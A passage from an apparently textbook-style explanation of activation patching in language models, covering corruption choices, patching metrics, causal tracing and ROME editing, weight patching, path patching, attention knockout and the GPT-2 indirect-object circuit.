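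Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and say they do not claim the noise results are "illusory or overly inflated". They recommend token replacement wherever possible, and noise when no similar word of the right length exists.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, by Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), repeats the comparison in a newer model with 8 billion parameters. The model's developers had planted a trigger of three Latin words that makes it switch from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues first corrupted the trigger with noise. They read the outputs and found that 6 out of 10 were garbage, such as repeated characters, code fragments and HTML tags. They then reran their main measurements with random common English words in place of the trigger.

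When they restored the residual stream at the last position after layer 7, 15 or 31, the results under the two corruptions differed by no more than about three percentage points. After layer 3, the patch recovered 1% of the effect under noise and 47% under neutral words. Heads in the next few layers still have to gather the trigger from earlier positions, which contain nothing coherent under noise. Kulumba and colleagues write that noise inflates early estimates, but here it lowered the estimate. The overall shape of their circuit was the same under both corruptions.

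Li and Janson tried a third option, replacing the subject's embeddings with a learned constant vector. They restored attention outputs at the last token of GPT-2 XL, again five layers at a time. With the constant, the best window, layers 30 to 34, recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the peak under noise was 20.2%. Around layers 15 to 23, the average was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise therefore localized the effect less sharply than the constant did, although it had given the sharper result in Zhang and Nanda's test of MLP layers. The constant's high peak is partly a product of its training, because Li and Janson trained it for each component to make the restoration work as well as possible. The near-zero scores elsewhere are better evidence, because they stayed low even though the constant was trained to raise them too.

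### What to measure

Patching studies commonly use four measures. Probability and log probability are computed for the right answer alone. Logit difference compares the right answer with one chosen competitor. KL divergence measures how far the model's whole output probability distribution is from the one in the clean run.

An invented example shows how they differ. The model can only output "Mary", "John" or "the". Their logits are 4, 0 and 4 in the clean run and 0, 4 and 4 in the corrupted run, so the probability of "Mary" falls from 49.5% to 0.9%. We then denoise three components, one at a time. Denoising the first raises the logit of "Mary" by 2, denoising the second lowers it by 2, and denoising the third raises the logits of both names by 2.

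| Effect of the patch | Raises "Mary" | Lowers "Mary" | Raises both names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" (percentage points) | +5.4 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| Log probability of "Mary" | +1.94 | −1.99 | +0.56 |
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Reduction in KL divergence from the clean run | +0.93 | −0.98 | −0.43 |

The first two components push equally hard in opposite directions, but measured by probability the harmful one looks seven times weaker. Its score can't fall below −0.9 percentage points, because a probability can't fall below zero. The change in probability also depends heavily on the starting probability. A push of +2 that adds 5 points in the corrupted run would add 38 in the clean run.

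Wang and colleagues had found two heads in GPT-2 small that push the model away from the right name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by token replacement, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A harmful head had to score below −0.027 to be detected, and they missed one of the two because it scored −0.022. When they used three unrelated names as the corruption, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both. They detected both heads under either corruption when they measured logit difference instead.

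The third column shows why the other measures can't replace one another. A component that promotes names in general helps the model predict that a name comes next, but doesn't help it choose between Mary and John. This component has no effect on logit difference and scores as helpful under log probability. It scores as harmful under KL divergence because in this run it mostly strengthens the wrong name. Logit difference is therefore the better measure for studying how the model chooses the name, while KL divergence suits a study of all the changes in the model's output, including those unrelated to that choice.

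Logit difference also has a weakness, because it rises even when a patch only lowers the wrong answer's logit. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They studied models in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. Restoring one expert in a Qwen3 model raised the logit difference by 0.463, of which 0.394 came from a higher logit for the true answer and only 0.069 from a lower one for the competitor. Yet the true answer didn't become the model's top choice in any of the 128 test cases, which can't be seen from the logit difference alone.

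The measure can also affect where a fact appears to be processed. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers at every token of the subject and compared the total effect at the last token with the total at the middle tokens. Under token replacement, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Under noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect by logit difference. Probability therefore gives much stronger support than logit difference for the claim that facts are processed at the last token of the subject.

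The choice of measure also affects searches for whole circuits. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) found a circuit of 141 connections when it used logit difference as the measure, and one of 332 when it used only the logit of the memorised text.

### One layer or several

Restoring a single MLP layer often has little effect, so Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring layers together, sliding this window through the model. With a window of five, the score plotted at layer 16 measures the effect of restoring layers 14 to 18 together. Zhang and Nanda compared this joint effect with the sum of the effects from patching each of the five layers separately. When they corrupted the prompt with noise and measured probability, as in the original work, the peak from joint patching was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects for windows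 of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

They suggest two reasons for the gap. A window stops corrupted information from re-entering between the patched layers, and several layers may carry out a step together that none can do alone. The measure can be a third reason, and may have been one when Vig and colleagues patched many neurons together. In the example above, suppose two layers each independently raise the logit of "Mary" by 2. Patched separately, they add 5.4 points of probability each, or 10.9 in total (calculated before rounding). Patched together, they raise "Mary" from 0.9% to 33.3%, a gain of 32.4 points. The window appears to triple their effect, although the layers don't interact. Measured by logit difference, the joint effect is exactly the sum of the separate effects.

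This can't explain everything, since Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap of at least 20% across all their combinations of measure and corruption. They advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small. With their learned constant, Li and Janson sometimes didn't need windows, as attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% alone.

### What researchers do now

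Many recent studies follow the 2023 advice on corruption. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of prompts with the same structure and length that differ only in a stated fact or rule. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies letter counting, changes "apple" to "ada" in the prompt "The number of a's in apple is". *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies models that produce mathematical formulas, cites Zhang and Nanda in rejecting noise and zeros in favor of averages and activations from other inputs.

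Noise remains common in studies of factual recall. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) presents causal tracing with noise as a representative method for locating facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the original noise level and restores windows of layers, because restoring a single layer has little effect. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) pairs different facts instead of adding noise, and patches Llama models eight layers at a time.

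Lu and colleagues also kept the original noise level but used more safeguards. They measured logit difference, used only facts on which the noise clearly weakened the answer, and repeated the main test at other noise levels. As a further check, they patched in the expert's activation from an unrelated fact. This changed the logit difference by −0.032, compared with +0.463 for the matching fact, so the matching patch restored something about that fact and did not just repair a noisy run.

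Researchers agree less on the measure. Kulumba and colleagues used logit difference, averaged over sets of French and English words, while Wong and colleagues used the logit of the clean answer alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lists both logit difference and KL divergence as current ways to score circuits. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) still measures probability. It looks for heads that push the model towards the right answer, so missing heads that push it away from that answer matters less than it would in a study of the full circuit.

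The 2023 advice still works as a set of defaults. Later work gives more reason to distrust noise in early layers, and the argument against using probability as the measure is arithmetic, so it applies to newer models too. But token replacement isn't neutral either, because each replacement tests something different. Kulumba and colleagues recommend checking any corruption against an alternative, and an easy first step is to read the model's output in the corrupted run.

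## Causal tracing and the role of MLP layers

Activation patching became widely known through a study of memorised facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of it called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model store these facts, and changed individual facts by editing the weights of one such layer. Later work has mostly questioned whether those layers store the facts, because a fact can take effect in one part of a model while being stored in weights elsewhere.

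### A thousand facts

Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (Seattle). They added noise of three standard deviations to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle", and measured the probability of the right answer. The noise lowered it from 27.0% to 8.5% on average, a drop they call the average total effect and report as 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one residual stream state at a time, at every layer and position, and recorded how much of the lost probability came back.

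Restoring states in the last layers at the last token of the prompt had a strong effect, as expected, since the model computes its answer there. The unexpected result was a second region, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. At its peak, layer 15, a single restored vector recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. (The paper's appendix puts the probability after this patch at 15.0%, which would make the effect about 6.5 points.)

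They then restored only the outputs of MLP layers, or only those of attention, in windows of ten neighbouring layers.

| Restored activations | Position | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP layers, centred on layer 17 | Last token of the subject | 6.6 |
| Ten attention layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Ten attention layers, centred on layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | about 8 |

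At the subject, MLP layers had four times the effect of attention. At the end of the prompt, attention dominated, with an effect at least as large as that of the MLP layers at the subject. Summaries that reduce the study to "facts are in the MLP layers" omit this effect of attention. The sizes of the effects also depend on using noise to corrupt the input and probability to measure the result.

Individual facts vary a lot around these averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive state was at "Windows", and the last word of the name hardly mattered. The model's answer about where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on "Madame". In another case, no MLP layers within the name were decisive, and the model seemed to guess from the word "performing" in the prompt that the person played the piano. Some of the 1,000 correct answers may therefore have been good guesses rather than memorised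 facts about the subject.

Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers at the subject tokens mattered more than in GPT-2, and they suggested that attention weights might play a larger part in storing facts in those models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer exception in Qwen-based models, where attention in the earliest layers contributed more to factual recall than the MLP layers did.

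### Freezing the MLP outputs

A restored state at the subject might already contain "Seattle", or it might contain only a clean representation of the name, which later layers still have to process. Meng and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate these cases. Suppose they restore the clean state $h_i^{(l)}$ at the last subject token $i$. At a later layer $n$, the residual stream there is

$$h_i^{(n)} = h_i^{(l)} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{n} a_i^{(k)} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{n} m_i^{(k)}$$

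Normally the model would recompute all the terms in both sums, but here they fixed each MLP output $m_i^{(k)}$ at its value from the corrupted run. The clean state could then affect the answer only along paths that avoid the MLP layers at that position.

Freezing the MLP outputs removed the effect of restoring states in the lowest layers but preserved most of the effect in higher layers. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such difference between layers. A clean representation of the name in a low layer therefore helps only if later MLP layers can process it. By the higher layers, the MLPs have already done most of the computation needed for the answer.

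The first experiment showed that restoring MLP outputs can bring back part of the answer, but it couldn't show that the early states depend on those outputs. Freezing the outputs showed this dependence, and the attention comparison makes it less likely that freezing just damages the model in general.

The experiment does not determine what the MLP layers compute. They might retrieve "Seattle", or they might only combine the pieces of the name into a representation of one particular landmark, from which components at later positions retrieve the city. Freezing the MLP layers would remove the effect of the early states in both cases.

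### What the MLP layers need from context

The tokeniser splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", and "le" alone isn't enough to identify Seattle. An MLP layer can't read from other positions, so attention heads have to bring the rest of the name to the "le" position before the MLP layer can add anything about the Space Needle. This may also explain the result for "Windows Media Player", since the first word is enough to identify the manufacturer.

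The question comes later in the prompt, so the MLP layers at "le" run without access to it. If they retrieve properties of the Space Needle, they probably retrieve several, and a later step has to select the city. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) describes three stages in its review of earlier work. Early attention heads gather the name at its last token, MLP layers add properties of the entity, and the final position queries the result for the requested property.

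An MLP site in a causal trace is therefore a place where the model turns information it has already gathered into a form that later attention heads can use. This needn't involve a memorised fact. For example, in a prompt that begins "Anna lives in London", a head could copy "Anna" to the position of "London", and an MLP layer could then combine the two so that later heads can match them to a question about Anna.

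### From restoring an answer to storing a fact

Meng and colleagues hypothesised from their traces that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and outputs memorised properties of it. In their account, these outputs add up over several layers, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well.

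The hypothesis is partly about weights, but causal tracing changes only activations and keeps the weights the same in the clean, corrupted and patched runs. If patching an activation has an effect, that shows the activation carries information the answer depends on, but not which weights produced that information.

In the earlier toy model B, the layer-5 head copies the city from the prompt into $u$, and the layer-7 MLP copies $u$ into $v$, which determines the answer. Patching the MLP output from the London prompt into the Rome run changes the logit difference from −4 to +4, a perfect score. Anna's city came from the prompt and is not stored in any of the model's weights, so a perfect score does not show that the MLP layer stores the fact.

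The Space Needle prompt doesn't name the city, so some of the model's weights must supply it. Those weights aren't necessarily in the component with the largest effect, which may amplify or reformat what an earlier layer retrieved. Restoring a state may also recover the answer because the state identifies the subject clearly, while weights later in the model supply "Seattle".

### Writing a new fact into one layer

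To test the storage hypothesis, Meng and colleagues edited weights directly. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer as a memory of key-value pairs. The key $k$ is the vector of neuron activations inside the layer, and the value $v = Wk$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs one new pair:

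1. **Key.** Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the neuron activations at the last subject token. The average is $k_*$.
2. **Value.** Search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps its continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original.
3. **Edit.** Change the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

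Here $C$, estimated from Wikipedia, describes how neuron activations vary and overlap across ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times $k_*^\top C^{-1} k$, which is close to zero when $k$ overlaps little with $k_*$ on this measure. The edit should therefore affect the Space Needle but few other subjects.

They tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements to which the model initially assigns low probability. An edit counted as successful if the new answer became more probable than the true one. In GPT-2 XL, this happened on 100.0% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On related subjects that should keep the old answer, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer matched ROME on the edited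 prompts but lowered the figure for related subjects to 40.4%.

After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he worked with a fellow physician and had invented the first vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, the same error it made before the edit. The edit therefore changed more than the wording of one sentence, but such edits work in only one direction. For example, an edit that places a landmark in Seattle does not make the model name that landmark when prompted with Seattle, which requires a separate edit.

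Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best at layer 18, close to the peaks in the causal traces. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they understood "not only where factual associations are stored, but also how".

But step 2 would find a suitable $v_*$ whether or not the layer held the old fact, because the search runs through the rest of the network and accepts any vector that leads to "Paris". An edit can therefore succeed by overriding "Seattle" even if other weights supplied that answer. The agreement between tracing and editing was stronger evidence than the success of the edits, but it was between averages over many facts.

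### Tracing and editing disagree

If tracing locates the weights that store a fact, then an edit should work better at a layer with a strong trace for that particular fact. In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability each layer's trace restored, using windows of five MLP layers. They also edited the fact at nine different layers, one at a time. Their main score for an edit was the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability:

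$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the trace and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest traces far from layer 6, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 achieved an average rewrite score of 99%.

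Hase and colleagues also used a regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the trace raised this to 94.8%. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast between layer and trace, because the average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for the trace to explain.

Their other tests make it hard to dismiss the result on these grounds. They repeated the comparison with paraphrases and related subjects, GPT-2 XL, another dataset and other editing methods, including fine-tuning. They also tried erasing or strengthening a fact instead of inserting a false answer. In these variants, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Much of the variance was therefore still unexplained, but adding the traces explained at most 3.2 percentage points more.

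The relationship was closest when they fine-tuned the model to give the true answer for a noised subject, the same input and goal as in causal tracing. Even then, the trace explained only about 3% more of the variance. A researcher editing a fact would still do better to ignore its trace and always choose an early or middle layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", and that an edit in one layer can override what others have accumulated. Meng and colleagues similarly conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable, but edits worked over a wider range of layers. Such interchangeability would be surprising, because arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers does great damage to the model.

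The explanation still assumes that a causal trace measures storage, which the lack of correlation doesn't support. Tracing may locate the stored fact while editing overrides it from elsewhere, or tracing may locate where the fact takes effect and reveal little about which weights store it. Hase and colleagues' data fit both readings. They conclude that tracing is about where the model carries information, while editing is about the separate question of where best to intervene. On that view, an edit's success or failure can't confirm or refute a causal trace.

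MLP weights can still store facts. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a formula to construct MLP layers that store a chosen set of facts and work inside a transformer. In a proof of concept, they changed the facts by swapping in a different MLP layer. Researchers know where the facts are in these models because they put them there, but they have to infer the location in a model that learned its facts from text.

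### Several layers for one fact

Hochman and colleagues offer a different explanation of the mismatch. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts on each model, and looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the entity before the model can answer.

Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with a matching prompt about Bill Gates. They first find the earliest layer after which the state at Merkel's name needs no further processing. To test a layer, they copy its state at that position into all later layers and check whether the model still answers "German". They then try to skip layers before that point, for example by passing the clean embedding of the name straight to layer 5 and filling the skipped layers with states from the Gates prompt. The model answers "English", so the jump was too long. A jump to layer 4 works, and the search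 continues from there.

On average, the required processing ended after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Most facts needed processing at several layers, which often weren't adjacent. In Qwen, 79% of the sets of layers skipped at least one layer, compared with 33% in Llama. For more than 80% of facts in both models, a less restricted search also found a different set of layers that could produce the answer.

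Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes any necessary step in this process, including steps in layers that don't hold the fact. This would explain why edits work in so many places, but they base this on patching results and didn't test it by editing. They also acknowledge that the alternative layers might play no part in an ordinary run.

They go on to say that models store a fact across several layers, but their method supports only the weaker claim that models need several layers to recall it. By their definition, a necessary layer may retrieve part of the answer, prepare the entity's representation for retrieval, or convert a retrieved value into a usable form. If a model needs five layers to recall a fact, all five may store part of it, or one may store it while the other four prepare its input or convert its output.

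### Swapping weights instead of activations

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, test the weights themselves. They start with a base model and a version of it that further training has specialised. The two have the same structure but different weights. The researchers give both the same input, replace one component's weights in the base model with those from the specialised version, and measure how much of the specialised behaviour appears:

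$$\text{score} = \frac{F(\text{base with swapped weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{specialised}) - F(\text{base})}$$

In their experiments, $F$ is the similarity between the model's internal state and a direction associated with following the instruction.

An invented example shows how this differs from activation patching. Component A outputs 0 in the base model and 1 in the specialised model, because training changed its weights. Component B has the same weights in both models and doubles A's output. B's output is the final output, so it is 0 in the base model and 2 in the specialised one.

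| Component taken from the specialised model | Output after swapping its activation | Output after swapping its weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 |

Activation patching attributes the behaviour entirely to B, because the behaviour acts through B's activation, which already includes the effect of A's new weights. Swapping B's weights changes nothing, because training changed the weights in A that produce the behaviour and left B's weights as they were.

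Sun and colleagues applied the method to instruction following. They found candidate sources in shallow layers, attention heads in the middle layers that collected and passed on signals from those sources, and later components that turned the result into a response. Activation patching alone could have made the middle heads look like the source.

They haven't tested factual recall, which would be harder to set up because the method needs two models that differ in the behaviour, and there is no natural "before" model for a fact learned in the original training. A low score is also weak evidence against a component, because its new weights may work only together with changes elsewhere. Even a high score locates only what the additional training changed. Swapping weights that both models share has no effect, even if those weights perform most of the task.

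### Facts spread over readable neurons

Researchers may be able to tell what each component contributes to a fact even when many components are involved. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study for the Anthropic Fellows Program. Earlier work had often described a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

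Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so its recall was spread out but still interpretable. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" when the prompt is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

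A neuron's weights fix the direction it writes to the residual stream, and the prompt determines only how strongly it writes and with which sign. This neuron's weights therefore store a way of promoting "John", but they don't store the authorship of the Gospel on their own, because other components have to activate the neuron for the right prompts. Deleting the neuron to remove the fact about the Gospel could also weaken the answer about the password tool, and other neurons might still promote "John" for both.

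## Following context through attention heads

Only attention heads move information between token positions, so a model can't use its context without them. To find the heads responsible, researchers often begin by patching the residual stream to see in which layers the information changes position. They then test individual heads in those layers and the connections between them.

### Layers against positions

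A layer-by-position map shows the effect of patching the residual stream at each layer and token position, one at a time. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, made such a map for the open model OLMo-2-13B, using pairs of prompts. In one pair, the source prompt began "the linguist will see the student", and the destination prompt had "actor" in place of "linguist". Both prompts then restated the sentence in the passive and stopped just before naming the person who sees the student, so the correct continuations were "linguist" and "actor". Zhang and McCoy ran the destination prompt with one activation patched in from the source prompt and measured how far the output moved towards "linguist". The effective position was the subject, where the two prompts differ, in early layers and the final token in late layers.

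As in the Poland example, the architecture alone guarantees this pattern before the first layer and after the last one. The informative part of a map is therefore the middle, which shows when the information moves and whether it stops anywhere on the way. Here is an invented map for a prompt that begins "Anna lives in London." and later asks for Anna's city:

| Patched after layer | At "London" | At the full stop | At the last token |
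|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Between layers 5 and 12, attention heads at the full stop copy the city from "London". Between layers 12 and 20, heads at the last token (or at positions in between) copy it onward. After layer 20, patching the activations at "London" has no effect, although a probe could probably still decode the city at that token.

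Zhang and McCoy also repeated their experiment with calculated activations in place of activations from a second run. They trained a small encoder to approximate each state as a sum of word-role pairs, such as "linguist" as subject and "see" as verb. They then used the encoder to calculate how the state should change when only the subject changes. Across layers and positions, the scores from these calculated patches correlated at 0.9998 with those from ordinary patches. In these very regular sentences, a patch therefore acts much like replacing one word in a fixed grammatical role.

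### Queries, keys and values

Once a map has narrowed the search to a few layers, the simplest test of a head is to patch its output. This measures the head's full effect on the answer but doesn't show why its output differed between the runs, since the head may have attended to a different position or copied different content from the same position.

Its queries, keys and values separate these cases. The attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ is

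$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $q_i$ is the query at the receiving position, $k_j$ is the key at the source position, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. Queries and keys decide where the head attends, and the values (the vectors $W_V h_j$ in the earlier formula) decide what it copies.

Consider an idealised head at the last token of "Anna lives in London. Ben lives in Rome. Q: Where does Anna live? A:". Its query represents the person in the question, its key at each city represents who lives there, and its value represents the city. A researcher could patch each of these separately:

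| Patched part | Prompt that supplies it | Head attends to | Head copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | First city | London |
| Query at the last token | The question asks about Ben | Second city | Rome |
| Keys at both cities | Ben lives in London and Anna in Rome | Second city | Rome |
| Value at the first city | Anna lives in Madrid | First city | Madrid |

Patching either the query or the keys produces "Rome", but the next step depends on which one matters. For the query, it is to find the earlier components that moved the person's name from the question to the last token, and for the keys, the earlier components that linked each city to its resident.

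Many newer models complicate this because several heads share one set of keys and values. For example, each layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so patching one shared key can change the attention of four heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) avoids the problem by patching each head's output before the output projection, where the heads are still separate. Some software copies the shared keys and values for each head so they can be patched separately. But heads in the same group can then have different keys, which never happens in the unmodified model.

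### Patching a single connection

A head writes its output to the residual stream, where many later components may use it, so patching the output changes the input to all of them. Path patching changes only what one component sends to another. Wang and colleagues introduced it for attention heads, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths through a network.

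They explain the difference with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, whose outputs both add to a residual stream:

$$y = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

The output of $f_0$ appears twice, once as a direct contribution to $y$ and once as input to $f_1$. Patching $f_0$ with its output on another input $x'$ changes both. To test only the connection from $f_0$ to $f_1$, a researcher changes one of them:

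$$y_{\text{path}} = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x')\big)$$

If $y$ stays the same, $f_1$ doesn't need the information in $f_0$'s output that distinguishes $x$ from $x'$.

For a connection between two heads in a transformer, which Wang and colleagues call the sender and the receiver, the procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the other prompt and store the sender's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store the outputs of all heads.
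3. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's output from the other prompt, and hold every other head at its original output. Record the query, key or value that the receiver would now compute.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, replace only that query, key or value of the receiver with the recorded one, and measure the change in the output.

The third run holds the other heads fixed, which removes routes through them. It recomputes the MLP layers between the two heads, so a route through an MLP layer still counts as part of the connection.

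Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated text. In "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head helps the model predict "athan". In that account, a previous-token head records at "athan" that the token before it was "N". At the second "N", the induction head's query matches this record in the key at "athan", and its value copies "athan" to the output.

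This account makes separate predictions about queries, keys and values. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept the original input on the paths that the account treats as important and used random text as the input to all other paths into the induction heads. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 0% means it does no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means the loss doesn't change on any example.

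| Paths kept on the original text | Values | Queries | Keys | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Adding first-layer heads' processing of the same token | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

The added paths raised the scores for values and queries a lot, but barely raised the score for keys. For keys, the relevant token is the one before the token to be copied. The keys also depended on tokens further back, which suggests that the heads match sequences of several tokens. Including this in the hypothesis raised the combined score to 55.2%. The final hypothesis, which also allowed one head to repeat earlier words regardless of what came before them, reached 73.5%. Patching the heads' whole outputs would have shown that the heads mattered, but not that the standard account was wrong mainly about their keys.

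A high score shows that the chosen paths are enough to reproduce the behaviour, but the model may use other paths too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components, where any set that contains a majority scores perfectly. *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of language models trained on different languages, describes path patching as the most widely accepted technique in the field but notes that on its own it only identifies important heads. Finding out what those heads do takes further experiments.

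### Blocking attention between positions

Attention knockout tests a connection between two token positions without a corrupted prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) sets the attention score from one position to another to minus infinity in every head of a layer. The softmax turns this into a weight of zero and rescales the other weights to add up to one, so blocking one source also amplifies the others. If a head puts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three positions, blocking the first changes the other two to 0.75 and 0.25.

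"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" (Geva et al., 2023) blocked attention between chosen tokens on about 1,200 factual prompts in each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). It blocked the last token's attention to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other earlier words ("is owned"), in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. This order suggests that information about what the prompt asks for reaches the last token first, and the matching property of the subject is retrieved afterward.

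To see what arrives at the last token, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the attention output there. In GPT-2 XL, the top-ranked token matched the model's final answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2%. When the answer ranked first in the attention output, its average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000, so the heads did more than copy an answer that was already prominent there. In 30.2% of these cases, some head's weights also mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer, so the heads' weights may hold part of the fact.

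Knockout can miss information that moved before the blocked layers or that travels through a third position. Blocking several layers together makes this less likely but the result less precise. Choe and colleagues used a broader knockout that blocks the whole output of an attention or MLP module, because they judged that the earlier method of freezing MLP outputs left too much of attention's influence in place. With this broader knockout, they confirmed that early attention layers contribute to factual recall in Qwen and DeepSeek models.

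### How GPT-2 small finds Mary

The best-known circuit found by path patching continues "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads as part of it. They sorted these into seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "and", after the first "John" | First "John" | Record which name came just before |
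| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Record where the name occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | "and" | Record the same by matching the previous-token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Last token | Second "John" | Steer the name movers away from the subject, John |
| Name movers | 3 | Last token | "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Last token | "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
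| Backup name movers | 8 | Last token | Varies | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first patched each head's direct path to the logits, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. This sharply lowered the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" for three heads and raised it for two others. The three helpful heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To check whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the early state at a name through each head's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding matrix. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign reversed, the two heads that had raised the difference when patched scored 98%.

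The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so something else must direct their attention to "Mary". To find it, Wang and colleagues patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, and found four heads with a large effect, called the S-inhibition heads. Patching all four together made the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

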